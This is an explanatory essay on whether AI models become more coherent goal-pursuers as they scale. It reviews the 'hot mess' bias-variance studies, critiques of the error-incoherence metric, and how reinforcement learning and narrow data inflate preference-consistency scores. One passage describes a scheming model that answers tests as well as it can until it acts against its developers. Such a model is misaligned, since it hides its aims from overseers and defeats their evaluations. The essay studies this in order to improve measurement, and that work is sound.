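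He tested the idea with a small survey. Volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior. The raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent, and this held for living creatures, organizations and AI models.

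Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several problems with it. The raters agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for incoherence. For example, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand less of what crows do. Low coherence also need not make an agent ineffective. He suggested that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently, so an agent whose total capability doubles while that fraction falls from 80% to 50% becomes 25% more effective. A reply, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, called the survey weak evidence against catastrophe and proposed looking at how much influence a system has on its environment instead.

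He suggested that if intelligence and coherence started to increase together, we should worry that AI systems were heading for the more frightening kind of misalignment. By the scores in *Utility Engineering*, the two already increase together. But the same increase would appear if models were only reading more carefully, so the scores cannot serve as his warning sign until researchers have separated greater coherence from more careful reading.

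### Dividing error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and their colleagues replaced the raters' impressions with measurements. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is consistent error, as when a student answers B every time but the correct answer is C. Variance is inconsistency between attempts, as when a student answers B, then D, then C.

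For multiple-choice questions, let *y* be the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct answer, and let *f* be the model's probabilities in one sample. The calculation also needs a typical distribution, *f̄*, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over all samples and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one. If *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then

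average error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*).

The first term is the bias, written in the paper as bias squared, and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It equals 0 when a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 when all of its mistakes are inconsistent. Since it is a share, it can go up even if bias and variance both go down.

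The team took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten random sets of worked examples and took three answers with each. They did the work in the summer of 2025, and the commercial models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, are now several generations old. To compare sizes within the Qwen3 family, they sorted the MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them, assuming it reasons longer about harder ones. Accuracy did fall as the reasoning got longer.

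Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Variance fell faster than bias on easy questions but more slowly on the hardest, so error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed level or rose noisily with size. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

Ordinary learning could produce this pattern. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a hard question may choose the same plausible wrong option every time, which counts as bias. With more knowledge, it sometimes chooses that option and sometimes the correct one, which counts as variance. With more knowledge still, it is right every time and contributes no error. As models grow, the easy questions reach the last stage while the hardest are still moving from the first stage to the second.

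### Longer reasoning and an artificial optimizer

The result Hägele and colleagues consider most robust is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held on GPQA, on SWE-bench, where models fix real software problems, and on most of the questions from Perez and colleagues about matters such as survival and shutdown. On one of these questions, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every sample, though the team chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

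Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so difficulty alone could explain the trend. To control for difficulty, the team split each question's samples at their median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. However, the set of answers that a person could defend may itself depend on the length of the argument. For many questions, a few lines of plausible reasoning can support only one or two options, while a page is enough to make a case for any of them. Samples with long reasoning would then scatter more because of the question, whatever model was answering it. Unlike spontaneous long reasoning, a larger reasoning budget, which a developer sets in advance, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

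The team also built a setting in which they knew the objective. They generated 20,000 paths of a simple optimization program moving step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. They then trained small language models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to predict the program's next step, writing the numbers out digit by digit. They ran each model on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the lowest point it finished.

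Larger models finished closer to the target. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. Every model trained on the same objective, but the balance between bias and variance changed with size because the larger models were better at carrying out the steps. The smallest models also stopped making progress partway along the path, which reduced their variance. By this measure, a model that stalls in the same region each time looks more coherent than one that keeps going and finishes in scattered places.

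### Why the ratio can rise as answers settle

Graham and colleagues examined how error-incoherence is calculated in the version that produced the Qwen3 results, where each sample is a single letter. In that version, the typical distribution *f̄* puts nearly all its probability on the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and every mistake counts as variance. They ran made-up answers through the team's own code and found that a model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

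Error-incoherence for a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that differ from the correct one. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions 30 times each. On 20 of them it always gives the same wrong answer, on 40 it is right 24 times out of 30, and on the other 40 it is always right. It departs from its usual answer 240 times and from the correct answer 840 times, so its error-incoherence is about 0.29. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer on only 5 questions, is right 27 times out of 30 on 40 questions, and is always right on the remaining 55. It departs from its usual answer 120 times and from the correct answer 270 times, so its error-incoherence is about 0.44. The larger model's answers vary less, but it scores as more incoherent because it makes fewer consistent errors, which add only to the denominator.

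Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with a second formula, which uses squared differences between probabilities. It has much the same property as the first. The model that is right eight times out of nine scores 0.89, and the one that is wrong eight times out of nine scores 0.11.

Graham and colleagues also reanalyzed the original answers with four other measures of consistency, including how often two samples disagree and how often a sample departs from the model's most common answer. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. The result was the same on GPQA. Three of the four measures don't depend on which answer is correct. Larger models therefore give more consistent answers to difficult exam questions. A model that knows more chemistry gives the same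 answer to a chemistry question more often, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of goals.

### What the critics disputed

Soon after the paper came out, RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's results do not support conclusions about goals. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same output whatever the input would be perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it almost never fails. He also thought the abstract emphasized the results selectively. Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions, and the slopes for Qwen3 looked to him like noise. He also rejected the team's conclusion from the artificial optimizer. In his view, the small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to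 reach it, so their failures are not evidence about a system that can reach the target but aims elsewhere.

The team conceded part of this. In a comment on the post, one member agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The later versions use the term "error-incoherence", and in the revised blog post Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post by another writer, attributes much of the dispute to people using one word for several things.

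On other points the team defended its position. One author accepted that a broken model with a fixed answer counts as coherent, but said the measure is meant to describe how errors divide between bias and variance, not how many there are. He expected scaling laws measured on current systems to predict the failures of future ones better than thought experiments do. He thought the model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would be a good one to have, since any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and from moment to moment.

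The last reply is only as strong as the link between exam errors and goals. A chemist with one lifelong ambition may still guess differently each time someone asks her about a reaction, simply because she doesn't understand it. Similarly, a model with a unified goal could show high variance on GPQA, and a model without one could show low variance. Scheming models present a further difficulty. The author classed scheming as bias because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that its developers don't want. That is true once the model acts, but until then it would answer the test questions as well as it could, and its remaining errors would come from ordinary ignorance.

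Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Bias can only be measured against a target, so their method needs questions with a correct answer, such as an exam question or a software test. A preference between a kayak and a horse doesn't provide one, and neither does a hidden objective. They also distinguish between bias that arises when a model departs from its training objective and bias that arises when developers chose the wrong objective. They expect the second kind to dominate as models become more capable.

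### Where capability and goal unification predict different results

If growing capability explains the trend in preference scores, consistency should rise just as much on rankings that involve no preference. Researchers could use the pairs method to ask which of two animals is heavier, or which of two cities is farther north, for a few hundred items. The cycle rate on these questions should fall with model size about as fast as it does for preferences about outcomes in the world. Goal unification gives no reason to expect a change in rankings by weight, so a much steeper fall on preferences would be evidence for it. The comparison isn't perfect, because weights have correct answers and preferences may not, but the steadier exam answers that Graham and colleagues found already fit the capability explanation.

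A second difference concerns preferences that a prompt assigns to the model. A larger model that is better at doing what a question asks should be more consistent in any role it is given, such as a miser or someone who cares only about horses. Under goal unification, the model's own ranking should have some property that the assigned rankings lack. It might contain fewer cycles, or it might influence the assigned rankings, so that a model told to choose as a miser keeps giving money away.

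If small models contradict themselves because they misread the options, plain explanations should also help them more than they help large models. A researcher could add a few sentences before each question on what each outcome involves and how many people it affects. On the capability account, this would close part of the gap in cycle rates. A small model that already understood the options but had no unified goal would go on contradicting itself. Taking the majority of several answers should likewise bring a small model's score closer to a large model's if its contradictions come from random error, but not if it reliably gives contradictory answers.

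The sizes of the individual changes also help show why consistency rose. In the table above, halving σ doubles every number that goes into Φ. The number for neighboring outcomes goes from 0.354 to 0.707, and the number for the kayak and the house goes from 0.707 to 1.414, so the second remains twice the first. If a fall in random error were the only cause, a larger model's values plotted against a smaller model's would lie on a straight line through zero. Learning from text would bend that line predictably, toward the ranking shared by other models trained on a lot of text. If a goal had formed, outcomes that serve it should move together even when they have nothing else in common, and they could move away from that shared ranking.

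## How reinforcement learning narrows outputs and raises consistency

A model may also give the same answer twenty times because training has left almost no probability on any other answer. Reinforcement learning often has this effect, even when other answers would receive the same reward. The consistency scores in *Utility Engineering*, which come from post-trained models, may therefore partly reflect how much each developer's training methods narrowed the outputs.

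### How entropy measures narrowing

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. If π(*y*) is the probability of output *y*, then

H(π) = −Σ π(*y*) log π(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gives the same output has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 0.69 nats, and an even choice among three outputs has 1.10.

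Researchers who study training usually calculate a model's entropy for each token (a word or word fragment) and average it over its responses. A small average can still leave plenty of variety. At 0.02 nats per token, a thousand-token response has 20 nats in total, the same as an even choice among about 485 million responses. A preference test that accepts only "A" or "B" gives the model a single token to vary, so if entropy on that token falls close to zero, the model gives the same letter almost every time.

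### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. If training only maximizes the expected reward, Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*), any split of the probability between the two correct answers is optimal. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that one optimal split puts all the probability on one correct answer.

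To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a number β, so training maximizes

Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where π₀ is the reference model. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) has to equal the same constant λ:

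*R*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] − β = λ.

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The objective is concave, so there is no other maximum.

With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct answer by e² ≈ 7.39 and leaves the wrong answer's weight unchanged. The weights become 3.69, 2.22 and 0.20. Dividing by their total, 6.11, gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03, and entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.78 nats. The two correct answers keep their ratio of five to three. As β shrinks toward zero, the probabilities approach 0.625, 0.375 and 0, with an entropy of 0.66 nats. At its optimum, a model trained with this penalty would therefore never put all its probability on a single correct answer.

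Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split entropy in a way that makes the source of this fall clear. If ρ is the chance of a correct answer, then

H = *h*(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋,

where *h*(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, and H₊ and H₋ are the entropies among correct and among wrong answers. In the example, ρ rises from 0.80 to 0.97 while H₊ stays at 0.66, so the whole fall comes from being right more often. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, which means that better accuracy would lower total entropy even if the correct answers stayed just as varied.

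### Why real training narrows outputs further

Many developers of reasoning models now leave out the penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the two correct answers at a ratio of five to three. The usual update rule then widens the gap between them.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) analyzes this rule, called policy gradient, in a simplified model where every answer has its own logit. One step changes an answer's logit by η π(*y*)*A*(*y*), where η is the step size and *A*(*y*), the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward. The average reward in the example is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, and the logits change by 0.10η, 0.06η and −0.16η. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the likelier one's logit rises more because the change is proportional to the answer's probability.

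Cui and colleagues show that, for small steps, the change in entropy is approximately the negative of the covariance between log π(*y*) and the change in the logit. Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely answers rise and those of unlikely answers fall. In the example it falls by about 0.032η. When they trained the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was largest on easy questions, where the model's most likely answer is usually right.

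Rewarding an unlikely answer has the opposite effect. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, find that a positive advantage typically narrows the distribution when −log π(*y*) is smaller than the entropy, and widens it otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 1.03, so rewarding the first answer (0.69) narrows the distribution and rewarding the second (1.20) widens it. But the model samples the first answer more often, so it gets more narrowing updates.

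Much of the narrowing comes from training on tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, trained three Qwen3 models, and entropy fell in all of them. They then repeated the training but, in correct responses, skipped every token to which the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. Entropy rose in all three models. The model loses little knowledge when these tokens are skipped, because it has practically learned them already.

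Random sampling can narrow outputs even when training favors no answer. Huang and colleagues studied a process in which a model repeatedly generates responses and trains on them, with the same reward for every response. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, and one batch happens to contain more of the first. Training might then move the split to 60/40, while a batch with more of the second might move it to 40/60. Averaged over the two cases, each answer's probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both. If the next step moves a 60/40 split to 70/30 or back to 50/50 with equal probability, average entropy falls again, to 0.652.

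They prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is concave along the possible updates, although any single step may raise it. Their theorem covers only this simplified process. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the evidence is that entropy falls more slowly when training subtracts an average reward from each response's reward, a standard way to reduce noise. They conclude that accumulated noise is one cause of the collapse, alongside the pull toward likely answers.

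Training can narrow a model's choices even when the reward does not target them. Lanchantin and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and more than 10% of the people were called Astrid. They then trained the model with a standard form of preference optimization, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer had the right file format. The people it described became even less varied, especially when it kept training on its own latest outputs. Because the reward did not favor any name, this narrowing does not show that the model preferred some names to others.

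### How far entropy falls in practice

Cui and colleagues trained eleven base models from four families, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion weights, on math and coding problems without a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start in every model and then declined toward zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

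Cui et al. (2025) found that performance *R* and entropy H followed the curve *R* = −*a* exp(H) + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, they predicted final math performance with an average error of 0.5 percentage points. Within that family, *a* and *b* also changed smoothly with model size. If this pattern is general, it is a serious problem for scaling studies that compare checkpoints, because later checkpoints would have higher accuracy and lower entropy. Their choices could therefore become more consistent as they became more capable, even if no preference had changed.

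Cui and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold under all conditions. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* describes the end state as nearly deterministic and notes that researchers still disagree about whether the collapse is an inevitable by-product of better performance.

The best evidence that this narrowing is avoidable comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems with GRPO, changing one setting at a time. GRPO is a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group average.

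One setting was the number of updates the program makes on each batch of responses. After the first update, the responses are off-policy data, meaning that a slightly outdated version of the model wrote them. Another setting was clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by 20% relative to the version that wrote the response. The upper limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, while one with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit almost at once. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, unlikely tokens with a positive advantage could keep gaining probability, and entropy increased during training.

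| Training setup | Entropy per token at the end | Average score on five math tests |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Bonus for entropy whenever it drops below its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |

The untrained model scored 20.4%, so every setup more than doubled its accuracy. But entropy differed by a factor of 30 between setups that scored within about a point and a half of each other. With the entropy bonus, accuracy kept rising while entropy stayed near its starting level, so the model could improve without losing variety. Less varied training data also tended to lower entropy.

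*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of prolonged training, reached a similar conclusion with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Without intervention, the model's entropy dropped early and stayed low. A small KL penalty, a higher upper clipping limit and an entropy bonus each reduced the problem, whereas sampling at a higher temperature during training only delayed it. The researchers eventually combined the penalty with the higher limit and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. The penalty then restrained how far the model moved between replacements, but not how far it could move over the whole run. Chen and colleagues go further by making the clipping limits depend on each token's probability, which lets them raise or lower entropy on a schedule.

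Developers can therefore largely choose a model's final entropy, and two equally capable models from different companies may differ greatly in how often they repeat themselves. Jin and colleagues found that entropy and the variety of phrases in a model's responses rose and fell together, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across four training runs.

They also found that training made the model overconfident. It assigned higher probability to both its correct and its wrong responses, and the gap between the two shrank. Pushing entropy lower made this worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it. The extra confidence would show up in a preference test as stronger preferences.

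Neither Cui and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested preference questions, such as a choice between kayaks and horses, so it is unclear how much math training narrows the answers to them. Jin and colleagues did find that the model's entropy on the text of the prompts themselves fell for instruction-following prompts, though less than for competition math. Some narrowing probably spreads to other topics, but it may affect preference questions less than math questions.

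### What sharpening does to the consistency scores

Sharpening means raising every output's probability to the same power, greater than 1, and rescaling, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. The KL formula gives exactly this result if the reward is proportional to the log of the reference probability, *R* = *c* log π₀ with *c* > 0. The optimum is then π₀ raised to the power 1 + *c*/β and rescaled. Raters who prefer familiar-sounding text would reward a model in roughly this way.

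If a model picks the horse over the kayak 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Sharpening with a power of 10 raises them to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 to 1, so the model then picks the horse 98% of the time. It is more confident, but it still favors the same option.

The effect on cycles depends on how the model's majority choices fit together. Suppose the model compares three outcomes in pairs and picks its favored option in each pair with probability *p*, here 0.6. If it favors the house over the horse, the horse over the kayak and the house over the kayak, its majority choices are ordered, and the cycle rate is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as for any fixed ranking with equally frequent slips. If it instead favors the kayak over the house, its majority choices are circular, and a cycle appears whenever all three answers follow the majority or all three go against it, with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³.

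| Majority choices | Confidence | Cycles | Single answers that the best ranking predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, 60/40 | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| Ordered, sharpened | 98% | 1.7% | 98% |
| Circular, 60/40 | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| Circular, sharpened | 98% | 95% | 66% |

Sharpening makes an ordered ranking look much better and exposes a circular one. Before sharpening, the two are nearly indistinguishable, with cycle rates of 24% and 28%. Sharpening raises confidence and the accuracy of the best ranking in both cases, so only the cycle rate reveals the circular choices.

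Real models have a mixture of ordered and circular triples. If a share *c* of triples is circular and every pair has the same split, the cycle rate is *c* + (1 − 4*c*)*p*(1 − *p*). Sharpening shrinks *p*(1 − *p*) toward zero, so it lowers the cycle rate whenever fewer than a quarter of the triples are circular, but never below *c*. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* had cycle rates under 1%, so nearly all of their majority choices must be ordered. Sharpening alone could not have produced that order, but it could have produced the fall in cycle rate with model size if the smaller models' majority choices were just as ordered and their answers less sharp.

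Random noise can narrow a model's outputs without making them more consistent. In the process that Huang and colleagues studied, each answer's probability stays about the same on average, so a 60/40 choice that drifts all the way to certainty ends on the majority side about 60% of the time. Suppose a model compares three options in pairs, and each choice favors the same ranking 60/40. If the three choices drifted to certainty independently, they would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 24% of the time, the same rate as before the drift. Choices in a real network share weights and would not drift independently, but a falling cycle rate is still some evidence that more than noise is involved.

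Reinforcement learning can also give a model a consistent ranking it didn't have before. According to the KL formula, training adds (*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*))/β to the log odds of choosing *x* over *y*, whereas sharpening multiplies the log odds the model already had. Suppose the reward comes from raters who rank the house above the horse and the horse above the kayak. Suppose also that it adds 1 to the log odds for each of those two pairs and 2 for the house over the kayak. The model with circular 60/40 choices would now favor the house over the kayak 83% of the time, and its cycle rate would fall from 28% to 14%. Its preferences have changed because it has learned the raters' ranking. This doesn't show that it has formed a goal, since the ranking may apply only to the kinds of question that the raters scored.

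### Repeating an answer and keeping one aim

Consistency can mean repeatability, which is how often a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, or agreement across situations, which is how often its answers to different prompts favor the same thing. Sharpening always raises repeatability, but it can raise or lower agreement.

Consider a model that picks the cheap option over the quick one 60% of the time when it books travel, and the quick option 60% of the time when it orders computing time. Two of its answers to the same travel question match 52% of the time. An answer about travel and one about computing time prioritize the same thing, either money or speed, 48% of the time. If we sharpen the probabilities by raising them to the 10th power and renormalizing, the first figure rises to 97% and the second falls to 3%. The model now almost always picks the cheap option for travel and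 the quick one for computing time, so its priorities conflict. If it had leaned equally toward the cheap option in both situations, agreement between them would have risen from 52% to 97%.

Goal unification predicts greater agreement across situations. If the model acquired a single aim of saving money, it should start choosing the slower, cheaper servers, which would reverse its majority choice on computing time. Sharpening with a common power can't cause this reversal, because it never changes which option is more likely. Counting how many situations have the same majority preference is therefore better than counting how often individual answers match. For choices close to 50/50, finding the majority takes many samples or access to the model's probabilities. A base model that researchers have sharpened themselves is a useful control, because sharpening leaves its majority choices unchanged.

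A model with a unified goal may still choose inconsistently between options that serve that goal equally well. If it only aims to save money, for example, it has no reason to prefer a blue ticket to a red one at the same price, so it could choose differently each time. A model with narrowed outputs might pick blue 98% of the time because its training text slightly favored blue. Consistent choices between options that serve the supposed goal equally well therefore suggest narrowing.

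The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, such as translating the questions, fall between the two kinds of consistency. They go beyond repeatability by showing that GPT-4o's ranking doesn't depend on a particular wording. But the underlying hypothetical questions stay the same, so a model that consistently behaved one way when answering them and another way when booking trains would still pass.

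High agreement among a model's majority choices doesn't prove that it has a unified goal. If raters reward frugality in travel, computing and home repairs, training may install three separate frugal habits whose majority choices match. Reinforcement learning can also reverse a majority choice, either because reward favors the other answer or because noise pushes a 60/40 choice to the minority side. Matching majority choices are most informative when they include situations that the reward never covered.

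### From variance to bias

Sharpening has a related effect on errors. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 exam questions. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on half of the questions and the wrong answer 60% of the time on the other half, so half of its answers are wrong overall. It departs from its usual answer 40% of the time, so its error-incoherence (roughly, departures divided by errors) is about 0.8.

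After sharpening with a power of 10, half of the model's answers are still wrong, because the gains on one half of the exam cancel the losses on the other. It departs from its favorite answer only 1.7% of the time, and its error-incoherence is about 0.03. Nearly all of its error is now bias rather than variance, although its accuracy and its favorite answer to every question are unchanged. If a model's favorite answers are mostly correct, sharpening also makes it more accurate, but its remaining errors still become more consistent.

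The overconfidence that Jin and colleagues measured fits this description, since the model gave its wrong responses higher probability too. A developer who gave the sharpened model the same exam twice would see almost the same mistakes each time and could easily attribute them to a fixed wrong objective, even though sharpening had not changed which answers the model favored.

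## How narrow training and test data raise consistency

Sharpening makes a model repeat the answers it already gives most often, but its consistency score also depends on the test questions and the sources of its training data. A test that covers only a few kinds of situation will miss contradictions that would appear in others. Training on text from a few sources makes a model's answers more alike, whether or not it has a goal of its own.

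### How a lopsided test hides a conflict

Consider again the model that favors cheap options when it books travel and quick ones when it orders computing time, and suppose it follows each habit every time. Researchers draw two test prompts at random from a set in which a share *s* concerns travel. The two answers favor the same thing if both prompts concern travel, with probability *s*², or if both concern computing time, with probability (1 − *s*)². Expected agreement is therefore

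*s*² + (1 − *s*)².

The same model's answers agree 50% of the time if half the prompts concern travel, and 90.5% of the time if 95% do.

The cycle rate can fall in the same way. Suppose the model ranks cheap over quick over reliable when booking travel, and quick over reliable over cheap when ordering computing time. The test includes each of the three comparisons once, with the situation drawn separately for each. Quick always beats reliable. A cycle appears only if the comparison of cheap and quick concerns travel, so that cheap wins, and the comparison of cheap and reliable concerns computing time, so that reliable wins. This happens with probability *s*(1 − *s*).

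| Share of prompts about travel | Agreement between two answers | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 68% | 16% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.8% |

The model produces as many cycles on the balanced test as random choice would, but on the most lopsided test its choices look like those of a model that follows a single ranking with occasional errors.

If models of every size have the same two habits, a lopsided test gives them all the same score, so it cannot produce a rise with size by itself. It can do so in combination with sharpening. If the model follows its habit in each situation with probability *p*, agreement becomes

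½ + ½(2*s* − 1)²(2*p* − 1)².

Suppose a small model follows its habits 60% of the time and a larger one 98% of the time. On the test with 95% travel prompts, agreement rises from 52% to 87%. On the balanced test it stays at 50%, because agreement rises within each situation and falls between them by the same amount. Researchers using the travel-heavy test would report that values become more unified as models grow, even though the two habits conflict more strongly in the larger model.

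Nearly all the evidence in *Utility Engineering* comes from questions about hypothetical events, so that test is also lopsided, no matter how many subjects its outcomes cover. Zhou and Ackerman tested each of their lists separately. A ranking that predicts choices well within each list does not show that the choices on different lists serve the same aim.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only answers from different situations. For the model with two fixed habits, agreement between such answers is 0% whatever the value of *s*. But researchers have to know where one situation ends and the next begins. If the model also treats business trips differently from holidays, a test that counts all travel as one situation will miss that conflict.

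### How Olmo 3 lost variety during post-training

Narrow training data changes the model as well as its consistency score. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the change through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release checkpoints from every stage of post-training. They studied 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion weights, so differences in model size do not affect the results.

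One checkpoint is the base model, and the other twelve descend from it in three lineages:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces that two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written. It then went through preference optimization and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and contained no reasoning traces.
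- RL-Zero is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for math, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

The researchers gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including summarization, math, programming, storytelling and contested questions about values, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. A separate program turned every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers measured semantic diversity as the average distance between these lists. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, taking the base model's diversity as 100%.

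| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity at the first stage, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the two teachers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its training answers. If two teachers both recommend the cheap option 95% of the time, a student that learns perfectly from them will too. If twenty teachers split evenly, their student will recommend it about half the time. The first student would look much more decisive on a preference test, but only because its teachers agreed.

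The comparison between Think and Instruct does not isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's supervised stage started from a Think model that had already been through supervised training and collapsed. Instruct then recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Broader data probably helped, but further training on any different examples might have undone some of the collapse. The two datasets also differ in format, and the researchers say only that where the collapse occurs varies together with the data. Both lineages ended up with about the same diversity, so the data seems to determine when a model loses variety more than how much it finally keeps.

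The result for RL-Zero is surprising given the entropy collapse that other researchers found in reinforcement learning. But entropy per token and diversity of meaning are different quantities, so one could fall without the other. The training also changed these models relatively little, so less narrowing is to be expected. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on a single try, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and Think 93%. Reinforcement learning on Instruct removed 37% of the base model's original diversity on the same problems.

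The kind of reward also made some difference. Models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those trained on code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues think a reward for passing software tests leaves fewer acceptable answers than a reward for following a format.

### Varied wording and contradictory answers

Post-trained models lost variety in meaning while using more varied words. On prompts asking for a story, the diversity of meaning in Think's responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone skimming two of these stories might think the model was inventive. Similarly, in a paraphrase test, a model that gives the same recommendation in sixteen different wordings may have learned the recommendation from its teachers, just as it would have learned a fixed phrase.

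The losses were largest on questions where people disagree. On PRISM, a collection of questions from people in 75 countries, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. But similar text can express different positions. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one statement follows from or contradicts another. By that measure, Think's answers to PRISM questions contradicted each other slightly more often than they supported each other, while the reverse was true of Instruct's. The researchers could not tell whether Think was presenting several legitimate views or was incoherent. A consistency test based on textual similarity would have given it a high score.

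### Turning off the reasoning

Think writes a chain of reasoning before it answers, and Instruct does not, so the reasoning format itself might make answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, which made the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but the diversity of the answers barely changed on most tasks. On PRISM it rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, and that developers cannot undo it by switching off the reasoning.

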